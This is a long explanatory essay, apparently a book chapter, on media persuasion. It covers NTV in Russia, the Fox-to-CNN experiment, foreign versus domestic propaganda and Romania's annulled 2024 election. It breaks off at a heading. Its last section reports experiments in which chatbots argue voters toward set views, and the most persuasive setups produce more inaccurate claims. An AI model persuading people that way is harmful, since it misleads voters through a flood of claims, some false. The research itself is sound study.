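In 1999 only one national television channel in Russia, NTV, was independent of the government, and a quarter of the population could not receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared that year's parliamentary vote in areas with and without its signal. They estimate that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Some people who would have voted for the government party may have stayed home instead of voting for the opposition.

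Areas without the signal may have differed in other ways. Enikolopov and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe, but others may remain. They therefore also looked at individuals, and found that NTV's viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition than their stated intentions a month earlier would suggest. Researchers have since applied the signal method to Russian television in Ukraine.

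NTV's estimated effect is more than ten times as large as Fox's. One explanation is that a single channel matters more when the government controls the others. *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, 2022) cites a similarly large effect in Italy, where independent digital channels arrived after Silvio Berlusconi had controlled most television for years. Another possible explanation is that the Russian government's party was only a few months old, so few voters can have felt much loyalty to it. American primaries are similar in that voters cannot rely on a party label.

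NTV was independent of the government but openly campaigned against the government's party. State-controlled Gazprom later took it over. Three evenings before the 2016 parliamentary election, NTV and the main state channel ran almost the same stories in a different order, including doping by American athletes and dirty tactics in the American election. Neither covered events inside Russia. TV Rain, a small online channel that was by then the only independent one, reported two Russian corruption scandals.

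Before that election, Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues gave free access to TV Rain to a random selection of the 1,211 people in a telephone survey. The offer reduced voting for the ruling party among people who got their news mainly from traditional media, as NTV had in 1999. Among those who relied on social media for news, it made the party's supporters more likely to vote for it and its opponents less likely to. The researchers suspect that social media use changes how people interpret other news. Giving voters facts that the government leaves out can therefore also make its supporters more loyal.

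### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The natural experiments measure votes but not what viewers learned. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied this directly in September 2020, while President Donald Trump was running for re-election, and published the results in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025).

In *Priority Theme Spotlight*, researchers told Picot that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN, and invited them to take paid surveys. They asked people to choose up to seven evening hours a week when they would be willing to watch CNN. Of the 763 who agreed, the researchers randomly chose about 40% and paid them $15 an hour to watch for four weeks. The rest were not paid to watch. The surveys included quiz questions about CNN's programmes to check that people were watching,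 and the paid viewers got 12.4 out of 15 right on average.

The viewers were committed partisans. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that 92% were Republicans and that they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Trump had spent years telling them that CNN was dishonest, so Broockman and Kalla thought the viewers might reject everything it reported.

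Three days after the payments ended, the paid viewers were 13 percentage points less likely than the others to agree that many more police officers would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won. They were 11 points less likely to think the president should focus on violent protesters rather than the coronavirus. They also became more supportive of voting by mail and less inclined to believe Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. Their rating of Trump fell by three points on a 0-to-100 feeling thermometer.

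The Fox News viewers' loyalties changed much less. They remained Republicans, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted in November. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, adds that their broader attitudes to race, climate change and policing hardly changed. They trusted Biden no more than before and did not come to like CNN.

Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes largely to partisan coverage filtering. According to their word counts, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, while Fox devoted 2,086. On the severity of the disease, CNN used 10,251 words and Fox 709. A regular Fox viewer could therefore be unaware of many of the president's mistakes even if she believed everything she heard.

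CNN also filtered the news, giving about one-fifteenth as much coverage as Fox to the Abraham Accords, the agreements that Trump's government had brokered between Israel and Arab states. The paid viewers were therefore moving from one biased source to another, and their new opinions were not necessarily more accurate on every subject. But they probably heard more of both sides than before, because they still watched some Fox.

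The experiment only tested switching from Fox to CNN. Broockman and Kalla could afford one test, and because the president was a Republican, they chose the audience most likely to be missing bad news about the government. Under a Democratic president, they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox. The experiment doesn't show whether those viewers would have learned as much. Everyone in it had agreed in advance to watch CNN for money, so Fox viewers unwilling to do so may have reacted differently.

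Two other experiments did test both directions, with weaker results. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2020), Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The offers changed which news sites people visited, and contact with opposing outlets reduced hostility towards the other party, but political opinions did not shift. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) describes paying people to make either Fox News or the liberal HuffPost their browser's homepage. Their feelings about the parties did not change measurably, but they trusted mainstream media less for up to a year.

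Once the payments to watch CNN stopped, most participants drifted back to their old habits. When Broockman and Kalla surveyed them again about two months later, their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started.

### Why some messages work and others don't

The amount of exposure explains part of the difference between ads and channels. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or about 23 hours in total, equal to nearly 2,800 thirty-second ads. Yet their rating of Trump fell by only 3% of the scale, while a single ad in Coppock and colleagues' experiments moved opinion of a candidate by about 1.2% of the scale used there. The ad's effect may have faded within days, so this comparison may overstate its relative strength. Still, hours of viewing alone cannot explain why beliefs about particular facts and risks changed so much more than opinions of Trump.

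Whether people have heard the information before seems to matter more. By October 2016 most Americans had heard the main arguments for and against Trump, so another ad added little. CNN gave Fox viewers information that Fox had hardly mentioned, and the letters in Oregon gave voters new information about their senator. New information is also easier to supply early in a campaign, in a primary between little-known candidates or in a country where the state controls most channels, and researchers find larger effects in these settings.

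In a general election, competing messages usually cancel each other out only for people who hear both. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Few viewers who share their channel's politics also watch the other side's channels. The rest can get months of one-sided coverage during an election campaign. The paid viewers returned to this kind of coverage when they went back to Fox.

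About a quarter of Republican primary voters watch more than eight hours of Fox a month. Because persuasion is easier without party labels, Fox may have more influence over who becomes the Republican candidate than over who wins the general election.

Trust helps persuasion but is not essential, since the paid viewers learned from a channel they disliked. The effect of trust is clearer in an experiment on social media creators during the 2024 US election. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. They encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December, and paid some of these participants for correct answers to quizzes about the videos. Some of the creators mainly covered politics, while others made videos on subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally mentioned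 a political issue.

Both groups moved left on policy by about 0.1 SD compared with people the researchers paid to follow entirely non-political creators. The mostly non-political creators had this effect with far fewer political videos, and their followers rated them as more trustworthy and informative. Similar messages by text and email generally had smaller effects. The opinion changes had weakened by January, but participants' donations still favoured liberal causes by about ten percentage points more than those of the comparison groups. Neither kind of creator measurably increased turnout.

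### Poor judgement or filtered facts

None of these effects shows by itself that voters judge badly, since a voter ought to change her mind when a trustworthy source tells her something new and relevant. But if the source filters what it reports, she must also decide what to infer when it reports nothing. If she overestimates how readily it would report her side's failures, she will think too well of her side, like the reader of the outlet that hid its own side's corruption.

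The CNN experiment suggests that many Fox viewers made this mistake. After a month, they were more likely, by 0.20 SD, to disagree that Fox would discuss something bad Trump had done. DellaVigna and Kaplan had suggested that Fox's effect on votes might be temporary if viewers were rational, because they would learn how biased the channel was and allow for it. But in 2020, after Fox had been on air for 24 years, its regular viewers still did not fully know what it left out.

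Viewers' behaviour after the payments ended is harder to defend as good judgement. Some fading of their new views is reasonable, since a belief about what Biden would do matters less once the election is over, and Fox kept supplying new facts that favoured its side. But people who had discovered that their channel hid the president's mistakes had a reason to keep checking another one, and most did not. Kalla told CNN that viewers "want to really just watch the side that makes them feel good". Williams would expect this, though Downs would blame the time it takes to watch a second channel.

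Habit may matter as much as either motive. Broockman and Kalla argue that people can get into the habit of watching a partisan channel for non-political reasons, even if they do not fully share its slant. Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up over half the audience of these channels. *Persuading the Enemy*, which combined free choice of media with random assignment, found that partisan outlets can polarise even people who would not normally choose them. The filtering also affects these viewers, although they did not come for justifications.

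Followers of mostly non-political creators had weaker grounds for trust than the Fox viewers had. Someone who has enjoyed a cook's recipes for months has good evidence about her cooking but almost none about her understanding of climate policy. All 20 of these creators belonged to a fellowship programme that supported educational videos on such issues, and the participants became better informed about politics. A propagandist could pay creators to spread false claims in the same way, and followers would have no more reason to be suspicious.

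## Whether foreign propaganda distracts from domestic deception

American prosecutors allege that Russia has already tried paying popular commentators in secret. In September 2024 they charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that journalists identified as Tenet Media. The company hired right-wing commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson. It published nearly 2,000 videos, which got about 16 million views on YouTube. Prosecutors did not accuse the commentators of any crime, and the three men said the scheme had deceived them too.

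Viewers who would have distrusted a Russian broadcaster had no chance to discount these videos. But the commentators had built their audiences without Russian help and already held similar opinions, so it is unclear what RT's money changed. Influence operations like this one are coordinated and usually disguised campaigns to sway a public. Several researchers think democracies worry too much about them and too little about domestic deception.

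### The distraction argument

Their argument combines five claims:

1. Most deceptive political content is domestic.
2. Foreign content has little effect on voters.
3. A falsehood does the same harm wherever it comes from.
4. Attention to foreign propaganda displaces attention to causes at home.
5. Treating speech as a security threat does damage of its own.

If the first three claims are true, domestic deception is the bigger problem. Whether working on foreign propaganda does any harm depends on the last two.

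Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts argued for the first claim in *Network Propaganda* (2018). They analysed millions of news stories and concluded that a closed network of American right-wing media, centred on Fox News, had done far more than Russian trolls to spread falsehoods around the 2016 election. In *The Bigger Threat Was Always Domestic*, Brooking and Shapiro (2021) applied the argument to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They compared the fear of foreign trolls to the fear of terrorism after 2001, which had led the United States into damaging overreactions. They also come closest to stating the third claim, which the others mostly take for granted, when they argue that polarisation and distrust let falsehoods spread whether the accounts posting them are foreign or domestic.

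Gavin Wilde, a former White House official for Russian affairs, argues in *From Panic to Policy* that researchers have not shown that foreign propaganda changes many minds, and that officials who blame it avoid responsibility for discontent at home. He cites a survey in 22 democracies which found that trust in institutions depends on domestic factors: whether people have a say in policy, whether politicians respond to their concerns and how corrupt the government seems.

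In a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, Wilde, Olga Belogolova, Lee Foster and Thomas Rid argued that Russian operatives mostly copy American rumours. In July 2023 J. D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, told a conference that he did not want to impoverish American grandparents to send Ukraine's president another yacht. Months later a front website for Russian intelligence falsely reported that the president's advisers had bought two yachts for $75 million. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, shared the article, and Vance repeated the claim. News outlets described Republicans as parroting Russian propaganda, although the rumour had circulated on the American right first.

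Although the Russian version copied the rumour, it may still have made it more believable. It turned a vague rumour into a news report with a number of yachts and a price. A reader who had heard the rumour at home and then found this report might think that two independent sources agreed.

### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

Most people who saw Russian propaganda on Twitter in 2016 saw very little of it. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis et al., 2023) matched survey answers from 1,496 Americans with the posts of every account they followed in the eight months before the election. The researchers counted the posts in each person's feed that came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, using a list of its accounts that Twitter had published.

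In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. Most participants received far fewer Russian posts than this average, because 1% of participants received 70% of them and 10% received 98%. If 1,000 users received 4,000 Russian posts a day in these proportions, ten would get 280 each, the next 90 would get about 12 each, and the other 900 would each get about one post every 11 days.

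Strong Republicans, the group least likely to need persuading, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most of these posts reached people because an ordinary account they followed had shared them.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's opinions in April with their opinions just before the election. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Donald Trump on the issues or come to see the candidates as further apart. The average association was about 0.05 SD for issues and 0.06 SD for perceived polarisation, and the researchers could rule out an association larger than 0.2 SD for 17 of the 18 measures. Modest effects are still possible, and most campaigns would welcome even a 0.1 SD effect, which is how far the social media creators studied by Chmel and colleagues moved their followers.

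For votes, the best estimate is that the posts lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare the upper end with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin and suggest that the posts probably did not decide the election. But if 0.78% of voters had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, his lead would have grown by twice that, about 1.6 points, which is more than his margin in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania or Michigan. Clinton would have won the presidency if she had carried all three.

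The study cannot rule out a decisive effect, but it gives no reason to believe in one. The estimated effect is in the opposite direction, and the posts mainly reached people who were going to vote for Trump anyway. The researchers could not assign the posts at random, and they know only what appeared in people's feeds, not what people read. They also did not study Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole that year.

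### A few people spread most false news

Research on false news in general finds the same concentration. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 1% of these voters received 80% of the links to fake news sites, and that 0.1% shared nearly 80% of them. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, report that the most prolific spreaders include political pundits with large followings, unreliable news outlets and influencers.

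Well-known people also get more attention for what they share. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2023) examined accounts that Twitter had verified, which at the time mostly belonged to public figures and organisations. Verified accounts made up less than 6% of the accounts posting links to unreliable sources about vaccines but received about 34% of the retweets.

These findings support the first claim, with a qualification. Studies that match accounts to American voter records exclude foreign accounts by design, so they cannot measure the foreign share of the total. The comparison with domestic news and politicians on Twitter is better evidence, though it includes all domestic political posts, whether true or false. It also comes from a large country whose citizens mostly follow domestic media. In a small country that shares a language with a powerful neighbour, foreign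 broadcasts may make up much of what people watch.

False news can also do harm when a small group of people sees most of it. People who receive hundreds of misleading posts a day may be beyond persuasion, but they can still donate money, threaten election officials or pass the stories on to relatives.

### The stolen-election claim

One of the most consequential falsehoods in recent American politics, that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election, came from Trump himself while he was president. He spent much of 2020 saying that postal voting would produce massive fraud, and early on 4 November, with millions of votes uncounted, he announced that he had won. He and his allies then lost more than 60 lawsuits over the result. His attorney general, William Barr, said that the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. The Associated Press later looked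 for every potential case of voter fraud in the six states Trump disputed and found fewer than 475. Joe Biden had won those states by a combined 311,000 votes.

In *Mail-In Voter Fraud* (2020), Benkler and colleagues studied 55,000 news stories and five million tweets from the months before the election. Attention to the claim of mail-in voter fraud did not start with social media but rose when Trump or other leading Republicans spoke about it on television, at briefings or on Twitter. Mainstream outlets then spread the claim further by reporting what the president had said.

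The claim was profitable. Defense One's *Americans Were Worried About the Wrong Threat* (2021), a reprint of Brooking and Shapiro's essay, reports that Trump raised more than $200 million from supporters by alleging fraud. Fox News broadcast accusations that the voting-machine company Dominion had rigged the count, and in 2023 it paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit. Internal messages from the case showed Fox hosts ridiculing the accusations while executives worried about losing viewers to channels that endorsed them. This resembles the market for rationalisations that Williams describes.

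About two-thirds of Republicans kept telling pollsters that Biden had not won legitimately. In *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, Matthew Graham and Omer Yair tested whether people were only showing loyalty, using methods that included rewards for honest or accurate answers. They concluded that most of these people sincerely believed what they said.

A Republican who believed the claim may have reasoned well from what she knew. She had heard it from a president she trusted, from the channel she watched and from friends who had heard it there, and few of these sources were independent of the others. Her mistake was to trust people who had much to gain from misleading her.

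Politicians in other countries have also misled their own voters. Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro attacked his country's voting machines without evidence before he lost the 2022 election, and his supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023. In Britain's 2016 referendum, the campaign to leave the European Union claimed that membership cost £350 million a week, a figure that ignored the money Britain got back. Democrats have also deceived the public. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson won authority to wage war in Vietnam after announcing two attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. Domestic deception has also exploited fear of foreign propaganda. In a 2017 Senate race in Alabama, operatives who supported the Democrat ran a small operation designed to make it look as if Russian accounts were backing the Republican, according to The New York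 Times.

Voters do not always accept their own government's misleading claims. Three days before Spain's 2004 election, bombs on Madrid trains killed more than 190 people. The government insisted that the Basque separatist group ETA was responsible even as evidence pointed to Islamists, who might have been retaliating for Spain's part in the Iraq war. Voters removed the governing party, although researchers disagree about how much the misleading statements, the attack and the war each contributed. Several independent Spanish news sources had reported the police findings before the vote. Trump's supporters could also read the court rulings, but most of the sources they trusted said the courts were wrong.

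### Foreign influence that moved votes

Television has had effects that the Twitter study did not find. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas studied Russian analogue broadcasts that spill over the border into parts of north-eastern Ukraine. Like Enikolopov and colleagues in their NTV study, they compared votes in neighbouring areas that differed in how well they received the signal. They looked at the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held after Russia had seized Crimea, and also surveyed people in the region. They estimate that Russian television substantially raised the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties.

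Russian television was very persuasive among Ukrainians who already leaned towards Russia, but had little effect on those who leaned firmly towards the West, and may have pushed some of them further away. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a town is split equally between the two groups, and broadcasts raise the pro-Russian vote from 50% to 62% in the first group and lower it from 5% to 3% in the second. The town's overall pro-Russian vote rises by five points, but the gap between the groups grows from 45 points to 59, which the overall figure doesn't show.

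As with NTV, other differences between places, such as closeness to the border, could explain part of the estimate. But the estimate is still much stronger evidence of foreign influence than anyone has produced for troll posts. The Ukrainian viewers could watch for hours a day in a language they understood, while the typical American on Twitter saw a Russian post every week or two.

Foreign propagandists can also reach voters through stolen documents. The communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian hacking probably helped Trump win in 2016, mainly by changing what American journalists reported. On 7 October, The Washington Post published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women. Less than an hour later, WikiLeaks began publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. The leak gave reporters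 a Clinton scandal to cover alongside the recording, and they covered the emails until election day. Moderators of the last two presidential debates also asked Clinton about leaked passages from her private speeches to bankers. Jamieson found that people who watched those debates became more likely to think that Clinton said one thing in public and another in private.

People who watch debates differ from people who don't, so this comparison cannot prove that the leak changed votes. Jamieson presents her conclusion only as probable. But the leak could have changed votes even if trolls persuaded no one, and Eady and colleagues expressly state that their findings do not cover this possibility.

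The emails were largely genuine but one-sided, since voters never saw the equivalent emails from Trump's team. American editors decided how much attention the hacked emails got, and they made the imbalance worse by treating each new batch as news.

The second claim is therefore too broad. Posts from fake accounts seem to have had little effect in 2016, but a foreign television channel swayed voters in Ukraine, and leaked documents may well have swayed voters in America. *From Panic to Policy* itself cites historical research suggesting that foreign powers have sometimes changed election results by secretly spreading scandals or disinformation, alongside threats, promises and campaign donations.

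### Whether the origin of a lie matters

A false story about a polling station can keep a voter at home whether its author lives in St Petersburg or Ohio, but in other ways the origin of a lie changes how much harm it does. A president has more reach and more trust than a troll, and can also act on his own falsehood. In January 2021 Trump telephoned Georgia's top election official and asked him to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there, which no foreign propagandist could have done. Critics and supporters of the distraction argument should both reject the third claim, because it understates how dangerous domestic leaders can be.

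Foreign deceivers are harder to punish than domestic ones. Voters can remove a dishonest government, and Dominion could sue Fox, but neither can do much to officials in Moscow. Disguising a foreign source also hides information that voters would use to judge the message. If viewers of the Tenet videos had known that Russia was paying, many would have asked why it wanted them to hear this. A domestic billionaire who hides behind a front group withholds the same kind of information, so the problem here is concealment more than nationality.

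Some legal scholars think that foreign interference is wrong even if it changes nobody's mind. Jens David Ohlin argues in *Election Interference* (2020) that it violates a people's right to govern itself, because outsiders pose as members of the community to take part in its decisions. By this reasoning, surveys of voters' opinions cannot establish that no wrong occurred. Ohlin proposes revealing who is speaking rather than banning foreigners from speaking.

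This argument justifies rules against secret funding but not much alarm, since the wrong does not depend on how many people an operation persuades. A leader's attempt to stay in power after losing an election attacks self-government more directly, so the argument doesn't make foreign interference the worse of the two. It is also no objection to a foreign leader who openly says which side she hopes will win, because her listeners know who she is and can give her opinion whatever weight they like.

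### Romania's annulled election

Governments cannot always tell whether the interference they face is foreign or domestic. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist sympathetic to Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. Two weeks earlier he had polled at about 3%. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, shortly after the government declassified intelligence documents about a campaign for him on TikTok.

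Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate* reports that Romania's intelligence service found more than 25,000 old accounts that had become active two weeks before the vote. Some imitated fan pages for the police and the security services. SRI (2024), the service's declassified note, says these gave the false impression that state institutions backed Georgescu. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) traced much of his reach to supporters who coordinated on Telegram and to influencers who did not disclose that they were paid. His main campaign hashtags got 1.4 billion views, some of them outside Romania.

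The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a centre-right party in the governing coalition with its own candidate, had paid for part of a TikTok campaign that many people assumed Russia had funded. According to Kroet (2024), in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*, the agency Kensington Communication gave about 130 influencers a script on the qualities of a good president. The script named nobody, but Calin Georgescu's name appeared in comments under the videos. The declassified documents had likened the campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine.

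The agency denies promoting Georgescu and says somebody hijacked its work. According to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the agency had chosen the hashtag "balance and sincerity", which became "balance and verticality" on FameUp, the platform that recruited the influencers. Prosecutors have not yet said who changed it. Pușcaș (2026) reported in *Misterul campaniei PNL care l-a favorizat pe Călin Georgescu persistă* on 4 December 2026 that the investigation was still open after almost two years.

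The videos from this campaign got 2.4 million views, less than 0.2% of the views for Georgescu's hashtags, so the Liberals' money can explain only a small part of his success. A Romanian businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, apparently contributed more. Buciu (2026) reports in *Stenograme* that Georgescu declared no campaign spending, while prosecutors allege that Peșchir directed millions of euros towards promoting him on TikTok, partly through rewards during live broadcasts. The table shows what investigators had established by December 2026.

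| Part of the campaign | Who was behind it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to TikTok users | Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman | Prosecutors have sent the case to trial |
| Scripts for about 130 influencers | The National Liberal Party, through an agency | The party paid, but nobody has shown who redirected the campaign |
| Offers to other influencers | FA Agency, a firm of South African origin | Its ultimate backers are unknown |
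| More than 25,000 dormant accounts | Unknown | Intelligence documents hinted at a foreign state, without public proof |

The official explanation has also changed. Kroet, like many foreign journalists, wrote that the court annulled the vote after receiving evidence of Russian interference. In November 2026 Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said that the election "was not annulled because of Russian influence". Within hours he clarified that the ruling did not rest directly on Russian interference, but that this did not rule out Russian attempts to interfere (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*). On 3 December he said that Georgescu had connections with Russia and that Russia had run a disinformation campaign, but he gave no details, according to Veridica's *Nicuşor Dan spune că are informaţii despre conexiunile lui Călin Georgescu*. He has promised them in a report that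 he has yet to publish.

The Romanian president's office now lists three grounds for the court's ruling: opaque algorithms and funding gave Georgescu an advantage online, his supporters spread advertising without the required labels, and he declared zero spending despite his prominence. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026) quotes the office's admission that the court's evidence "was incomplete at the time of the ruling". The office says later checks confirmed the evidence. It also argues that Georgescu's jump from 3% to 23% makes it obvious that the distortion changed the result.

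That last step is weak because the jump shows only that many people changed their minds late or that the polls had missed them, not that undeclared money was the reason. Some voters may have heard of Georgescu through a paid video and then liked what he said. Persuasion research in other countries has not found an effect close to 20 points from a few weeks of online videos, though an unknown candidate in a crowded first round has more to gain than a famous one.

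The Romanian case does not fully support either side. If Russia was involved, it worked through Romanian money, influencers and discontent. If it was not, the focus on Russia drew attention away from the domestic questions of how a candidate could hide his funding and why the electoral authorities did not stop him sooner. Four days before the vote, the election bureau had ordered the removal of unlabelled material about Georgescu, and enforcing that order did not require knowing whether the money was foreign.

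### What the focus on foreigners costs

People seem able to worry about foreign and domestic deception at once. Brooking and Shapiro cite surveys from before the 2020 election in which 81% of Americans feared that viral disinformation could decide the presidency and 75% were concerned about foreign interference. But newsrooms have limited space. A week before the election, Wardle (2020) complained in *The Media Has Overcorrected on Foreign Influence* that journalists still preferred stories about Russian bots to stories about dishonest officials, domestic hoaxers and online groups that taught people to reject all expertise. She was drawing on her own observations as a misinformation expert, and nobody appears to have measured how much domestic coverage the foreign stories displaced.

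The evidence is clearer that talk of foreign propaganda can discredit people who have nothing to do with it. In October 2020 the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Biden's son Hunter. More than 50 former intelligence officials wrote that the story had "the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", though they admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Journalists later authenticated many of the emails. In a 2024 interview that Belogolova and colleagues quote, the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi called protesters' demand for a ceasefire in Gaza "Mr. Putin's message". Voters who accept such statements may dismiss true information, or fellow citizens' sincere opinions, as enemy propaganda.

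Exaggerating the influence of foreign propaganda can also help the propagandists. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's Twitter campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. Doubts about whether Trump had won fairly in 2016 may have made it easier to believe that Biden had not won fairly in 2020. This is speculation that the researchers cannot test with their data, but it fits the experiments in which warnings about false content made people doubt true content too.

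Security agencies also pose risks. Wilde points out that the US military set up a network of fake social media profiles to promote its messages, much as Russia had done. Romania's court went further than any agency by cancelling an election in which more than nine million people had voted. AUR, a hard-right party that opposed the annulment, used that number in the title of a report of over 400 pages, which *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Rachieru, 2026) describes. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun in May 2025, which Dan won. Whether or not the annulment was justified, it gave Georgescu's supporters a grievance based on fact, in addition to the false claims they had heard.

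However, governments have a good reason to treat foreign operations differently. Officials who decide which citizens are spreading disinformation can silence their critics. France tries to avoid this by limiting its monitoring agency, Viginum, to foreign digital interference. This narrow remit can protect domestic speech, even if it looks like a distraction from domestic deception. It works less well when foreign money funds domestic commentators, as with Tenet, because investigators then have to examine what citizens say and who pays them.

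American policy has since moved sharply in the direction sceptics of the foreign threat might have wanted, though for different reasons. In February 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and narrowed criminal enforcement of the law that requires foreign agents to register. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, which the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused of censoring Americans. If attention to foreign threats had been crowding out work on domestic ones, these closures should have freed resources for that work. But the administration also cut work on domestic election falsehoods and cancelled research grants on misinformation. One government's choices are a poor test, particularly when its leader is the main source of the stolen-election claim, but they show that cutting work on foreign deception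 does not automatically shift attention to domestic deception.

The European Union took the opposite approach. In November 2025 the European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield. The plan includes support for independent and local journalism and a centre where member states can share information about foreign manipulation. Brooking and Shapiro had recommended supporting such journalism in the United States, where they blamed the closure of more than 300 newspapers for making national politics more partisan and reporters easier to distrust. Local newspapers help readers check lies from their own politicians as well as from foreign governments, and funding them doesn't require knowing where a lie began.

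## Experiments in which an AI argues with voters

Unlike a newspaper report, a chatbot can answer each voter's objections as she raises them. To measure how persuasive this is, researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement, such as that the minimum wage should rise, from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanges typed messages with an AI instructed to move her view in a particular direction, and rates the statement again. A control group skips this conversation or talks with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Answers can change even when nobody argues, so the researchers count only the change beyond the control group's.

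### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The issues came from a list of 707, and a conversation lasted about nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points, although views on an unfamiliar policy are easier to change than views of a presidential candidate. This is several times the effect of a typical campaign ad.

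Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it has information about each voter, as many people fear. They gave the models participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and trained some models on data such as age and party. This personalisation made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. The experiment measured only the effect of having this extra information, since any chatbot can adapt to what a person types during the conversation.

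Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The instructions mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the patient, non-judgemental style of some canvassers, worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

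The researchers then counted the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that led the AI to make more claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

The team also made models more persuasive by using 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second AI to predict which replies would change people's minds. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second AI picked the most promising one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist with a modest budget could therefore have built a model as persuasive as one a leading company had released the year before. All these models are now well behind the best ones.

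### The most persuasive versions were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, after confirming that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. The table shows how several changes to the models affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on opinions | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
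|---|---|---|
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (GPT-4o, March 2025 version) |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies (freely available models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the AI to copy persuasive conversations (freely available models) | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Telling the AI to invent information instead of using real information (one large model) | −0.7 | −2.5 |

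The last two effects on opinions could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points. The AI made about 22 factual claims in each such conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims from the most persuasive version, compared with about one from the average version, but also about three times as many accurate claims.

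The false claims were probably a by-product of trying to supply many facts. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, and once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones gave an extra advantage. Training models to copy successful conversations also made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. But a campaign that chooses its chatbot only for its persuasiveness may end up with an inaccurate one, even if nobody on its staff has decided to lie.

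### Candidates in three countries

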